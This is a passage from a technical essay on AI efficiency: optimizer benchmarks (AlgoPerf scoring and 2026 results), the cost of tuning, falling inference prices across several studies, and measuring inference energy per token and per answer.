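| 1 | 10 | 15 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | missed | 1 | none |

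A's profile is 2/3 from τ = 1 to τ = 2, because it is the fastest on two workloads, and 1 from there to τ = 4. B's profile is 1/3 up to τ = 1.5 and 2/3 after that. The scores are

A: (2/3 × 1 + 1 × 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.89

B: (1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 2.5) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.61.

Equivalently, a submission earns (4 − r) ÷ 3 points on each workload, where r is its time divided by the fastest time, and its score is the average. Reliability counts for more than speed, because a submission loses a third of a point for taking twice as long as the fastest but the whole point for missing the target.

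A submission's score also depends on the other submissions. If a third submission finished workload 1 in five hours and missed the target on the other two, A's score would fall to 0.78 and B's to 0.44, even though neither had changed. Scores from different years or tracks are therefore not comparable. To measure progress over time, Dahl and colleagues recommend the geometric mean of the best submission's raw training times.

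### The first competition

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) analyses the results of the first competition, which drew 18 submissions from ten teams. Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning track, taking 28% less time on average than the baseline, a tuned version of AdamW with Nesterov momentum (NAdamW). Like Muon, Shampoo treats each weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling every parameter separately. Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track and was the only entry to beat that track's baseline, taking 8% less time.

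These averages treat a missed target as if the submission had reached it just as time ran out, which makes unreliable methods look faster than they are. For example, one entry came third by average speed-up with valid results on only four of the eight workloads.

One self-tuning entry, whose tuning counted toward its measured time, tried three configurations of NAdamW in turn. On the DeepSpeech workload it took 1.45 times the external-tuning budget, compared with 0.65 times for the baseline, which used a single configuration.

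Scoring the AlgoPerf entries took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight Nvidia V100 chips. The organisers had included variants of the workloads with small changes to the models, to catch methods that fitted the benchmark too closely. These variants hardly affected the ranking, and Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended dropping them to save compute.

### The 2026 results

The 2026 results cover 13 submissions, all on the self-tuning track. Several methods appear twice, once for each of the software libraries PyTorch and JAX. The table shows seven of the 13, with ranks in brackets.

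| Submission | Targets reached (of 9) | Score by time | Score by steps | Score with targets 10% easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 6 | 0.568 (1) | 0.525 (1) | 0.607 (3) |
| AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW (PyTorch) | 6 | 0.519 (2) | 0.515 (2) | 0.521 (7) |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 5 | 0.441 (5) | 0.395 (6) | 0.685 (1) |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 4 | 0.423 (6) | 0.422 (5) | 0.599 (4) |
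| Muon (JAX) | 3 | 0.285 (10) | 0.310 (9) | 0.451 (9) |
| AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 3 | 0.246 (12) | 0.264 (11) | 0.625 (2) |
| Single-worker DiLoCo (JAX) | 2 | 0.130 (13) | 0.167 (13) | 0.232 (13) |

Most optimizers need a learning rate that decreases on a schedule, so the user has to decide in advance how long training will last. Schedule-Free AdamW avoids this by averaging successive versions of the model. It came first even though it missed the targets for the language model and both image classifiers. No submission reached the target for one of those classifiers, ResNet-50.

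The second-place entry was labeled AdEMAMix, a method that adds a slow-moving average of past updates to AdamW. Its settings phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, but the workloads last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the average was barely phased in. Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that the entry was in effect well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth, although it was among the fastest on the language model.

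Muon lost points almost entirely by missing targets. Its PyTorch version reached four of the nine targets, which limited its score to at most 0.444, and it scored 0.423. It was the fastest submission on two workloads, and on the molecular one it took less than a third of the winner's time.

Small changes to the targets therefore change the ranking considerably. With every target 10% easier, Muon rises from sixth to fourth, and at 12% it comes first. The entry that was in effect AdamW drops from second to seventh. Easing all targets by the same percentage makes some much easier to reach than others. With targets 10% easier, the NAdamW baseline needs only 5% of its original time for click prediction, but 75% for the language model. The original ranking suits users who need the last percent of accuracy, while those who would accept slightly less might choose Muon.

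### Steps, seconds and code

Optimizer papers often count steps because a step count doesn't depend on the hardware or the quality of the code. Dahl and colleagues' 2023 tests gave SAM, whose steps take 1.5 to 2 times as long as AdamW's, a score of 0.73 by steps and 0.12 by time. Part of the gap arose because they had planned SAM's learning-rate schedule for a fixed number of steps, and it was too slow for the time limit.

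In the 2026 results, no entry moves more than one place when the ranking uses steps instead of time. DiLoCo and the JAX version of Muon gain a little because their steps make good progress but take longer. The comparison is a weak test because a run that hit the time limit still counts as a failure, and because submissions choose their own batch sizes, so the amount of data per step can differ.

The two Muon entries show how much the implementation can matter. At each step, Muon adjusts every matrix of updates so that no direction dominates. In the simple version, all four chips repeat the whole calculation. The "sharded" version divides the matrices among the chips and uses lower precision. On click prediction, a step of the simple JAX version took 1.96 times as long as the baseline's, and a step of the sharded PyTorch version 1.24 times. The two entries also used different hyperparameters,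 so Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

| Library | Code | Hyperparameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAX | Simple | JAX entry's | 0.285 |
| PyTorch | Simple | JAX entry's | 0.297 |
| PyTorch | Sharded | JAX entry's | 0.314 |
| PyTorch | Sharded | PyTorch entry's | 0.423 |
| PyTorch | Simple | PyTorch entry's | 0.383 |

Sharding added 0.017 with the first set of hyperparameters and 0.040 with the second, better set. Changing the hyperparameters added 0.109, so most of the difference between the entries came from tuning.

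The choice of library also affected other entries. A step of Schedule-Free AdamW on the DeepSpeech workload took less than a fifth as long in PyTorch as in JAX, because the organisers had switched off a faster JAX routine that contained a bug. On ResNet-50, a step took 2.4 times as long in PyTorch as in JAX. The two versions reached different sets of targets and finished first and fifth.

### How much performance depends on tuning

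The leaderboard reflects the configuration each entrant chose, which may be far from the best. To measure how much tuning matters, Kasimbeg and colleagues sampled 100 configurations for each of four optimizers and ran every configuration on all nine workloads. They gave each run a speed-up score, the base time budget divided by the time to reach the target. A score of 1 means the run needed the whole budget to reach the target, and 2 means it needed half.

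They then averaged performance over the nine workloads in two ways, once with the best configuration for each workload and once with the single configuration that had the best average. Retention is the second average divided by the first, which is the share of the tuned performance that remains when every workload has to use the same settings.

| Optimizer | Best configuration per workload | One shared configuration | Retention | Failure rate |
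|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.973 | 0.927 | 47.0% | 71% |
| NAdamW | 1.509 | 0.989 | 65.5% | 70% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.403 | 0.583 | 41.5% | 85% |
| DiLoCo | 1.279 | 0.786 | 61.4% | 1% |

The failure rate is the share of configurations with an average score of 0.2 or less. Muon is clearly the best of the four if the user can tune it for each workload, but NAdamW is slightly better if the user has to use one configuration for all workloads.

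The learning rate and momentum mattered most. For NAdamW, the best learning rates for the two speech workloads barely overlapped, even though both models trained on the same dataset. Dahl and colleagues had similarly found in 2023, using a fixed number of training steps, that each of 100 NAdamW configurations did at least 16.9% worse on some workload than the best configuration for that workload.

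DiLoCo takes a series of ordinary AdamW steps and then one larger step in the overall direction. Its failure rate of 1% is less impressive than it looks because Kasimbeg and colleagues sampled its learning rate from a narrow range, with the highest value about three times the lowest. The highest was 1,000 times the lowest for Muon and 10,000 times for AdEMAMix. A narrow range around good values leaves little room for failure, and finding that range is itself a form of tuning.

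Dahl and colleagues had already shown how strongly the search range can affect results. They tuned AdamW with 20 trials from a broad range and 20 from a narrower range within it. The narrower range gave better results on all eight workloads, and reduced the error on ResNet-50 from 24.3% to 23.3%. The failure rates therefore depend on the search range as well as the optimizer, and do not show that DiLoCo, which came last on the leaderboard, is inherently easier to tune.

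The four optimizers also have different numbers of hyperparameters, and 100 trials cover a search space less thoroughly when it has more dimensions. Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that users face the same difficulty. Their paper gives inconsistent counts of three or seven hyperparameters for NAdamW, five or nine for Muon, and four or five for DiLoCo.

Some of the finishing times are projections. If a run missed its target, Kasimbeg and colleagues fitted a curve to its progress and estimated when it would have reached the target, assuming that progress continued along the same curve. They counted the estimate if it fell within twice the time budget, so a run that never reached its target could still score between 0.5 and 1.

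Using an ordinary average also means that one very fast workload can raise the whole score. Muon's leaderboard entry reached the molecular target in about a sixth of the base budget, a speed-up of 6, which alone would add 0.67 to an average over nine workloads. That workload may account for much of Muon's lead in the first column.

### Adding tuning to the bill

The external-tuning track limits the number of trials but still reports only the fastest trial's time. In the first competition, Distributed Shampoo took 24% less time than the self-tuning version of Schedule-Free AdamW on the seven workloads that both completed. But it had five trials per workload, while Schedule-Free AdamW had one. If a developer ran the five trials on five machines and stopped them all when the first one finished, they would use 5 × 0.76 = 3.8 times as much machine time as Schedule-Free AdamW. Distributed Shampoo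 is therefore the better choice for someone who has idle machines and needs a result quickly, but not for someone who pays for every machine-hour.

Self-tuning scores also leave out some tuning. An entrant may run a long search beforehand and submit only the winning configuration, as long as it is the same for every workload. Dahl and colleagues accept this because settings that work on many different tasks have some chance of working on new ones. AlgoPerf entrants also know the target and the time budget in advance, while a developer with a new task has to find out how long to train and what result to expect.

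For large models, developers usually tune on small runs and transfer the settings, so tuning may use only a fraction of the final run's compute. That can still cancel a small gain. Wen and colleagues measured a 1.1-fold speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters, which saves about 9% of the final run's compute. If finding the right settings takes 100 extra trials, each with 0.1% of the final run's compute, tuning uses 10%, slightly more than the speed-up saves.

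If the same settings then work for ten such runs, tuning adds only 1% to each run and the new optimizer is worthwhile. For a developer who has to tune again for every model, tuning would take more than the optimizer saves. A published speed-up should therefore come with the number and size of the tuning trials, the ranges searched, and evidence of how well the settings work on other models.

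## The falling price of inference

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference, which means running the trained model, every time someone uses it. A method can make one cheaper and the other more expensive. With the Chinchilla constants, a model with 6 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.12 after 370 billion training tokens. A model half that size can reach the same loss after about 880 billion tokens. Training the smaller model takes 19% more compute, so it scores worse on measures of training efficiency. But it needs half as many FLOPs for each token it processes afterwards, so its total compute, including training, is lower once it has processed a little over 400 billion tokens.

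Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which adds to the cost of every use. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that these steps made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running such models on benchmarks. The share depends on the reasoning effort, which the user can set. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, raising GPT-5.5's effort from "high" to "xhigh" increased the share from 76.7% to 85.5%. Higher effort often brought only small gains in accuracy.

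### Price per token and price per benchmark

Companies usually charge software developers by the token, with one price for the text a model reads and a higher one for the text it writes. These prices are easy to look up, but comparing them is fair only if the models use similar numbers of tokens.

Suppose an old model costs $10 per million output tokens and writes 1,000 tokens per question. A new reasoning model costs $2 per million and writes 20,000. On a test of 200 questions, ignoring the input, the costs are

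old model: 200 × 1,000 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $2

new model: 200 × 20,000 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 = $8.

The price per token fell by 80%, but the price of completing the test quadrupled. If both models get the same score, the customer is worse off.

Token prices can also hide an improvement. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell about threefold, even though each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token.

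### How *The Price of Progress* measures the fall

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of running a whole benchmark. They collected token prices from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis's website, covering April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the lowest price any provider charged by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs.

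The three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (a test of software engineering) and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. If a model's price changed, the new price became another data point. GPQA Diamond had 138 data points from 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified had only 21 from 19 models.

For each benchmark they fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(y / (1 − y)) + β₂ × t + error,

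where y is the model's score as a fraction and t is time in years. Because the formula includes the score, β₂ describes how the price changes between models that perform equally well. A β₂ of −1.67, for example, means that the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

The main analysis includes only models that were on the Pareto frontier when they appeared, meaning that no existing model both scored higher and cost less. Gundlach and colleagues reason that a customer who cares about cost would choose from this group. The table shows the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column removes the effect of cheaper hardware.

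| Benchmark | Models | No Pareto filter | Pareto frontier | Pareto frontier, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | All | 3.8× | 5.3× (2.4× to 11.5×) | 3.7× |
| GPQA Diamond | Open-weight | 1.2× | 4.6× (2.2× to 9.6×) | 3.2× |
| AIME | All | 7.0× | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) | 8.2× |
| AIME | Open-weight | 2.7× | 4.7× (1.9× to 11.3×) | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 1.6× | 4.7× (0.7× to 32×) | 3.3× |

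Gundlach and colleagues summarise the results for all models on the frontier as a fall in price of 5× to 10× a year. The interval for SWE-bench Verified is so wide that prices on that benchmark may not have fallen at all.

### Separating algorithms from hardware and competition

Better algorithms are only one reason for prices to fall. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, split the price of a token into factors:

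price per token = effective parameters × (actual parameters ÷ effective parameters) × (FLOPs ÷ actual parameters) × (dollars ÷ FLOP).

Effective parameters represent model quality. Distillation and longer training let a smaller model match a larger one, which lowers the second factor. Storing and reusing earlier calculations lowers the third, and cheaper chips lower the fourth. The formula leaves out profit margins, though a company can also cut its price by accepting a smaller one.

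*The Price of Progress* deals with profit by looking at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can offer the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. To remove the effect of cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, and divide by 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43:

GPQA Diamond: 4.6 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 3.2

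AIME: 4.7 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 3.3.

They attribute this remaining fall of about 3× a year to algorithms, which here include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. Ho and colleagues' estimate for training compute is also close to 3× a year, but the two figures measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

The Pareto filter is the weakest step. Without it, the price of open-weight models on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2× a year, and after the hardware adjustment the factor is 0.85×, which means that algorithms made no contribution. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to many developers optimising for other goals, such as speed or abilities that the benchmark does not test. But the filter can also create a trend, because it keeps an expensive early model and drops an equally expensive later one. Even if prices varied at random around a constant level, the remaining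 models would seem to get cheaper. The figure of 3× therefore describes only the models with the lowest prices for their performance, and may overstate how fast even those prices fell.

The hardware adjustment is uncertain too. The 30% comes from Epoch AI's "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year". Read literally, that means dividing by 1.3, which raises the estimates for algorithms to 3.5× and 3.6×. But the estimates may be too high by a larger amount, because chips can improve at inference faster than their arithmetic speed suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page for November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. If some of that difference comes from better memory or connections between chips, an adjustment based on the price of arithmetic would attribute hardware gains to algorithms.

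Gundlach and colleagues interpret the gap between closed and open-weight models as a sign of shrinking profit margins. In the table, prices for all models fell 1.2 times as fast as those for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, and 2.5 times as fast on AIME. Margins alone cannot easily explain both ratios, since a company charges the same price per token for science as for mathematics. The leading closed models may have improved more at mathematics, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

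The open-weight comparison is also limited if developers distil an open model from a closed one, because the open model's low price then depends partly on what another company spent on training.

### Higher estimates and faster falls at the top

The best-known earlier estimates are much higher. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2025) tracked the lowest price per token at which any model could match former record scores on six benchmarks. Depending on the score, the price fell between 9× and 900× a year, with a median of 50×. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40× a year.

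*The Price of Progress* offers three explanations for its lower figures, some more convincing than others. One is that Cottier and colleagues compared prices per token, which doesn't account for answers getting longer. But they had excluded reasoning models for this reason, and they checked six of their trends against the cost of running the whole benchmark. The largest difference was between 400× and 200× a year, too small to close the gap.

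Cottier and colleagues' data go back further, but this does not seem to explain their higher estimate, because the median rate of price decline rose from 50× to 200× a year when they removed models from before January 2024. The end date may matter more, since their data stop in February 2025 and do not show whether the steepest falls continued.

The small number of models is the best explanation. Cottier and colleagues had 36 prices in total and required only four for a trend. For one score on GPQA Diamond, the price fell from $6.00 to $0.18 per million tokens across four models in under eight months. The 33-fold fall is real, but extrapolating it to a full year gives about 260×. In its February 2026 article, Epoch AI considers the earlier data less than ideal, partly because developers may have targeted the benchmarks, and puts the fall very roughly at 5× to 10× a year.

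Both studies found that prices fell fastest for models with high scores. Gundlach and colleagues divided the models into bands by their score on GPQA Diamond and tracked the price of the cheapest model in each. The price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 in the lowest. Cheaper hardware would account for most of the decline in the lowest band. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of more capable models may rely more on distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. In the band from 40% to 60%, the price dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open-weight ones, which looks more like a price war than a technical advance.

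### Prices since November 2025

Newer data suggest that how fast the price of an ability falls depends on how long ago a model first reached it, as well as on its level. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The price fell 13× a year on average, with rates of 7× to 10× for games and 16× to 19× for mathematics. The price of matching a score fell at a rate of 75× a year just after a model first reached it, and at 4.7× a year two years later.

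They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium before competition removes it. This could also explain why prices fell fast in the highest GPQA Diamond band, since models had reached those scores only recently. If so, part of the fall comes from the loss of a temporary profit and is little evidence of a change in the cost of running the models.

One of Roodman and Bye's examples shows how much a pricing decision can affect the measured fall in price. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. According to Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, OpenAI announced Luna on 26 June 2026 and cut its price by 80% on 30 July. The dates suggest that the comparison uses the reduced price. At the original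 price, the fall would have been about 145-fold, or 28× a year instead of 81×.

OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to run Luna in those five weeks, but it also had a commercial reason to cut the price. Woolf notes that without the cut, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese competitor. Such pricing decisions would not affect a measurement of the energy a model uses for the same work.

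A broader price index shows a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4), but it did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

This is consistent with the figure of 13×, because Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including many that a cost-conscious customer would avoid, while Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest. The index also uses prices per token. Zhu tried to calculate the price per completed task too, but could not tell from the data whether it had fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's record of the cheapest options.

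Zhu also tested what happens if developers have trained on benchmark questions, deliberately or not. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale showed signs consistent with this. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated price decline under all three of Zhu's methods for handling measurement error. Under two of the methods the reduction was large, at 0.40 and 0.51 a year in natural logarithms. The main estimate, a decline of 40% a year, is itself 0.51 in the same units. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly and still exaggerate how much better the new ones are, and this error affects any estimate of the price at a fixed score.

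Prices have fallen again since the end of Zhu's data. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported in October that several public indexes of token prices had fallen sharply in recent months, which raised doubts about the strength of demand for computing power. A fall caused by weak demand would look the same in these studies as one caused by better algorithms.

### Why the best models cost more to run

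The best available model has become more expensive to run, even as the price of reaching any fixed score has fallen. On the three benchmarks in *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running the record-holding model grew 3× to 18× a year, because developers built larger models that reason for longer. Each of these trends is based on only five to seven record-holders.

An invented example shows how both can happen at once:

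| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of matching last year's best score | $10 | $1 |
| Cost of running the best model available | $10 | $50 |

A customer who is satisfied with last year's quality now pays a tenth as much as last year. One who always uses the best model pays five times as much as last year, because the better score now costs 50 times as much as the old one.

Some progress on benchmarks therefore comes from spending more on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast scores rose with and without an adjustment for price. Among models on the Pareto frontier for GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year, but only by 0.68 at a constant price, so higher spending accounts for about half of the improvement. Spending mattered less on AIME, where the adjustment lowered the yearly rise from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench Verified, where it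 lowered the rise from 1.1 to 0.89. The adjustment made no difference among the seven record-holders on GPQA Diamond, but seven models are too few to reliably separate the effect of price from that of time.

Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long the higher cost lasts. Ord, a philosopher, argues that recent training methods work largely by teaching models to make use of longer outputs, which leaves users with a lasting cost. Epoch AI points out in reply that his evidence comes from models that were the best available at release, so it leaves out how quickly other models match them for less. If prices fell 10× a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also says the fall in prices might slow, because very small models may be unable to do some kinds of work however developers train them, and because heavily distilled models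 tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

Anyone who needs the best result immediately can pay a large premium. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) tests AI agents on engineering design problems in physics. On one of its two groups of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.417 at an average cost of $32.98 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.399 at $4.59. GPT-6 Astra cost about seven times as much for a score less than 5% higher.

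## Energy measured at the hardware

Energy use is a more direct measure of efficiency than price. A company can cut its prices without becoming more efficient, but the electricity used per answer changes only with the model, the software, the hardware and how busy the machines are. But energy is harder to measure than price, and two careful measurements of the same model can differ several-fold.

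### Metering energy

Most AI chips have built-in sensors that report power in watts. A researcher reads the sensor at short intervals, multiplies each reading by the length of the interval, and adds up the results. The total is in joules (one watt for one second) or watt-hours (3,600 joules).

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured energy use every 50 milliseconds. CodeCarbon, a common tool, takes a reading every 15 seconds by default, which is too slow to measure the energy used for a short answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues caution that software readings can be wrong by 10–15%. When a researcher compares two methods on one machine, this error cancels out if it is the same in every run, but not if it varies with the workload.

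MLCommons, the consortium behind AlgoPerf, also runs an energy benchmark. It requires an external power meter for inference tests on hardware from small edge devices to servers. Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024) describe the benchmark's rules in *MLPerf Power* and warn against using a chip's rated power instead of a measurement. Rated power is a limit used to design the cooling, and it is often far higher than what the chip draws.

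### Where to draw the boundary

A chip's sensor misses the rest of the server and the building around it. Google measured all of these for its Gemini assistant in May 2025, using readings from the machines' power supplies. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, give this breakdown for the median text prompt:

| Component | Energy (watt-hours) |
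|---|---|
| AI chips in use | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The total is about 1.7 times the energy of the chips alone. Google also tried a narrower method, closer to a typical benchmark, which counted only the chips in the most efficient tenth of its data centres. That gave 0.10 watt-hours, less than half the total. The factor of 1.7 reflects Google's spare capacity and unusually efficient buildings, so it may not apply to other companies.

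The measurement boundary can change which machine looks more efficient. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) compared Nvidia's GB10, a small desktop computer, with its RTX PRO 6000 graphics card. For the same work, the GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy as the card when only its graphics processor was counted, and 1.03 times as much when its whole chip package was counted. The narrower GB10 reading leaves out memory, which the card's sensor always includes.

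The server is usually the best boundary for measuring energy when comparing algorithms. Tschand and colleagues exclude the building's overhead because an efficient cooling system could hide an inefficient machine-learning system. Measuring only the graphics chip would miss the energy used by any work that a method moves elsewhere in the server. Brunborg's speedrun record, for instance, uses the machine's CPUs to build its table of text statistics.

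### Why joules per token vary for the same model

Batch size, the number of requests a chip processes together, often has the largest influence on energy per token. A chip draws some power however little work it does, and larger batches spread that power over more tokens. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5. Yang and Armour tested the extreme case of one request at a time on a server with eight H100 chips. Throughput fell 11-fold but power fell only 1.5-fold, and each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average.

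Differences in batch size explain much of the disagreement between published figures for energy per query. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) collected measurements for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and adjusted them to a common number format. Two studies with realistic batches gave 0.04 and 0.05 watt-hours per query. A third, which processed one request at a time, gave 1.01.

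Longer answers raise the energy per token as well as the number of tokens. A model keeps intermediate results for every token in a conversation, so long answers fill the chip's memory and leave room for fewer requests. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on one Nvidia B200 chip, first for ordinary conversation and then for science problems with reasoning switched on:

| | Conversation | Problem solving |
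|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Average output tokens | 627 | 7,035 |
| Joules per token | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Joules per answer | 95 | 2,192 |

Each problem took 11 times as many tokens, and each token took twice as much energy, so an answer used 23 times as much.

Lower precision can increase or reduce energy use, depending on batch size. Chung and colleagues found that in batches of 8 to 16 requests, FP8, an 8-bit number format, used more energy than 16-bit numbers in all seven comparisons, with a median increase of 30%. In batches of 65 to 256, FP8 used less in 11 of 12 comparisons, with a median saving of 11%. Converting numbers between formats adds work, and small batches don't involve enough arithmetic for the chip to benefit from the faster format.

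Adding a chip can save energy. On one H100, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could handle only 64 requests at once. A second chip provided enough memory for 2,048 and cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that automatically tuning such settings sometimes saves more than 40% of the energy without changing what the model computes.

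A figure in joules per token therefore describes a model together with its workload, software and hardware. *Position* (2026), which calls for energy reporting in inference research, recommends stating the measurement boundary and comparing such figures only at the same answer quality and speed of service.

### Eighty-six models on six machines

In October 2026, Yang and Armour published the broadest comparison of measured energy with benchmark scores. They tested 86 open-weight models from 11 families, with 0.8 to 400 billion parameters. Many can run with or without a reasoning mode, so there were 134 configurations. The seven benchmarks cover instruction following, general knowledge, science, mathematics (two tests), programming and software tool use. The six machines range from a desktop graphics card to the eight-chip H100 server.

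Yang and Armour measured the chips' energy use while the models answered the benchmark questions. They always kept more requests waiting than each machine could accept, so its batches stayed as full as memory and the software's limits allowed. They discarded the first 10% and last 15% of each run, when batches were filling up or emptying. A model's score is its average over the benchmarks, and its energy is the geometric mean over them, which keeps the benchmarks with the longest answers from dominating.

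The main comparison covers 82 configurations in three groups, each on one machine. Only 21 lie on their group's Pareto frontier of score against energy. The others typically used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as a lower-energy alternative with at least the same score. In the worst case, IBM's Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours per benchmark, while Google's Gemma 4 26B without reasoning scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours.

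The frontier is fairly robust. Yang and Armour repeated the calculation 2,000 times with random variation in scores and energy, and 18 of the 21 stayed on the frontier in at least 85% of the repeats.

Two further comparisons kept the machine fixed and changed one thing about a model:

| Change | Pairs | Energy | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning switched on | 44 | 3.7× | +4.5 points |
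| FP8 instead of 16-bit weights | 28 | 0.73× | −0.15 points |

FP8 saved about a quarter of the energy and barely affected the scores. With full batches, it saved energy in 27 of the 28 pairs, which fits Chung and colleagues' finding that the format helps at larger batch sizes.

Reasoning gave less consistent results. Eight of the 44 models scored lower with it, partly because Yang and Armour capped answers at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark. With reasoning on, 17% of answers hit the cap, compared with 3% with reasoning off. Yang and Armour then raised the cap for four models, whose scores on a 2026 mathematics competition rose by 7 to 25 points. Across that test and a programming benchmark, the models used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy with the higher cap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from last to first of the four in mathematics, so anyone comparing models' energy use needs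 to state the output limit as well as the machine.

### FLOPs and tokens as proxies for energy

Metering takes effort, so researchers often use FLOPs or token counts instead. The usual estimate of two FLOPs per active parameter for each token can be a poor guide to energy use. Qwen 3 has a mixture-of-experts version with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, and a dense version with 32 billion. The mixture-of-experts version needs about a tenth of the FLOPs per token, but Chung and colleagues found that it used between a quarter and a third of the energy. A larger version, with 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters active, needs fewer FLOPs per token than the dense model but used more energy, because its parameters take up the memory of several chips.

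Moving data also uses energy that a FLOP count misses. In Tschand and colleagues' results, a recommendation model did 6% more arithmetic per input than an image classifier but used 2.3 times as much energy.

Ranking configurations by token count put 18–24% of the pairs in Yang and Armour's study in the wrong order for energy. Two Gemma models on the same graphics card wrote almost the same number of tokens, yet one used 23 times as much energy as the other. When Yang and Armour drew the frontier using tokens instead of energy, only 40% of the configurations on the energy frontier stayed on it. Token counts still tracked energy better than active parameter counts did. Their rank correlation with total energy was 0.70 to 0.79, compared with 0.28 to 0.52 for active parameters.

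### Comparing methods on one machine

Yang and Armour ran the same group of models on four machines. The GB10 used 0.53 to 0.62 times as much energy at the chip as the RTX PRO 6000, and a pair of older A6000 cards used 1.9 to 2.2 times as much. The order of the models hardly changed. The rank correlation between the RTX PRO 6000 and each of the other machines was 0.99, where 1 would mean an identical order.

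A researcher can therefore rank methods by energy on one stated machine and expect large differences to hold on similar machines. Absolute figures in joules are not directly comparable across different machines, so a method that uses 100 joules on a GB10 may be less efficient than one that uses 150 joules on an RTX PRO 6000.

The correlation is weaker evidence about small gains. Energy use varied so widely among these models that their ranking could stay almost the same even if a 10% saving on one machine disappeared on another. All four machines also used Nvidia chips, the same serving software and full batches.

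Results can differ more between chips when the need for fast responses limits the batch size. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the older H100 at matched response speeds. The B200 used a median of 35% less energy, but the change ranged from 82% less to 53% more, depending on the model, task and speed. The choice of chip could therefore easily change which of two models uses less energy.

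### Joules per correct answer

Energy per token ignores both how long the answers are and whether they are right. A broader measure combines all three:

joules per correct answer = joules per token × tokens per answer ÷ accuracy.

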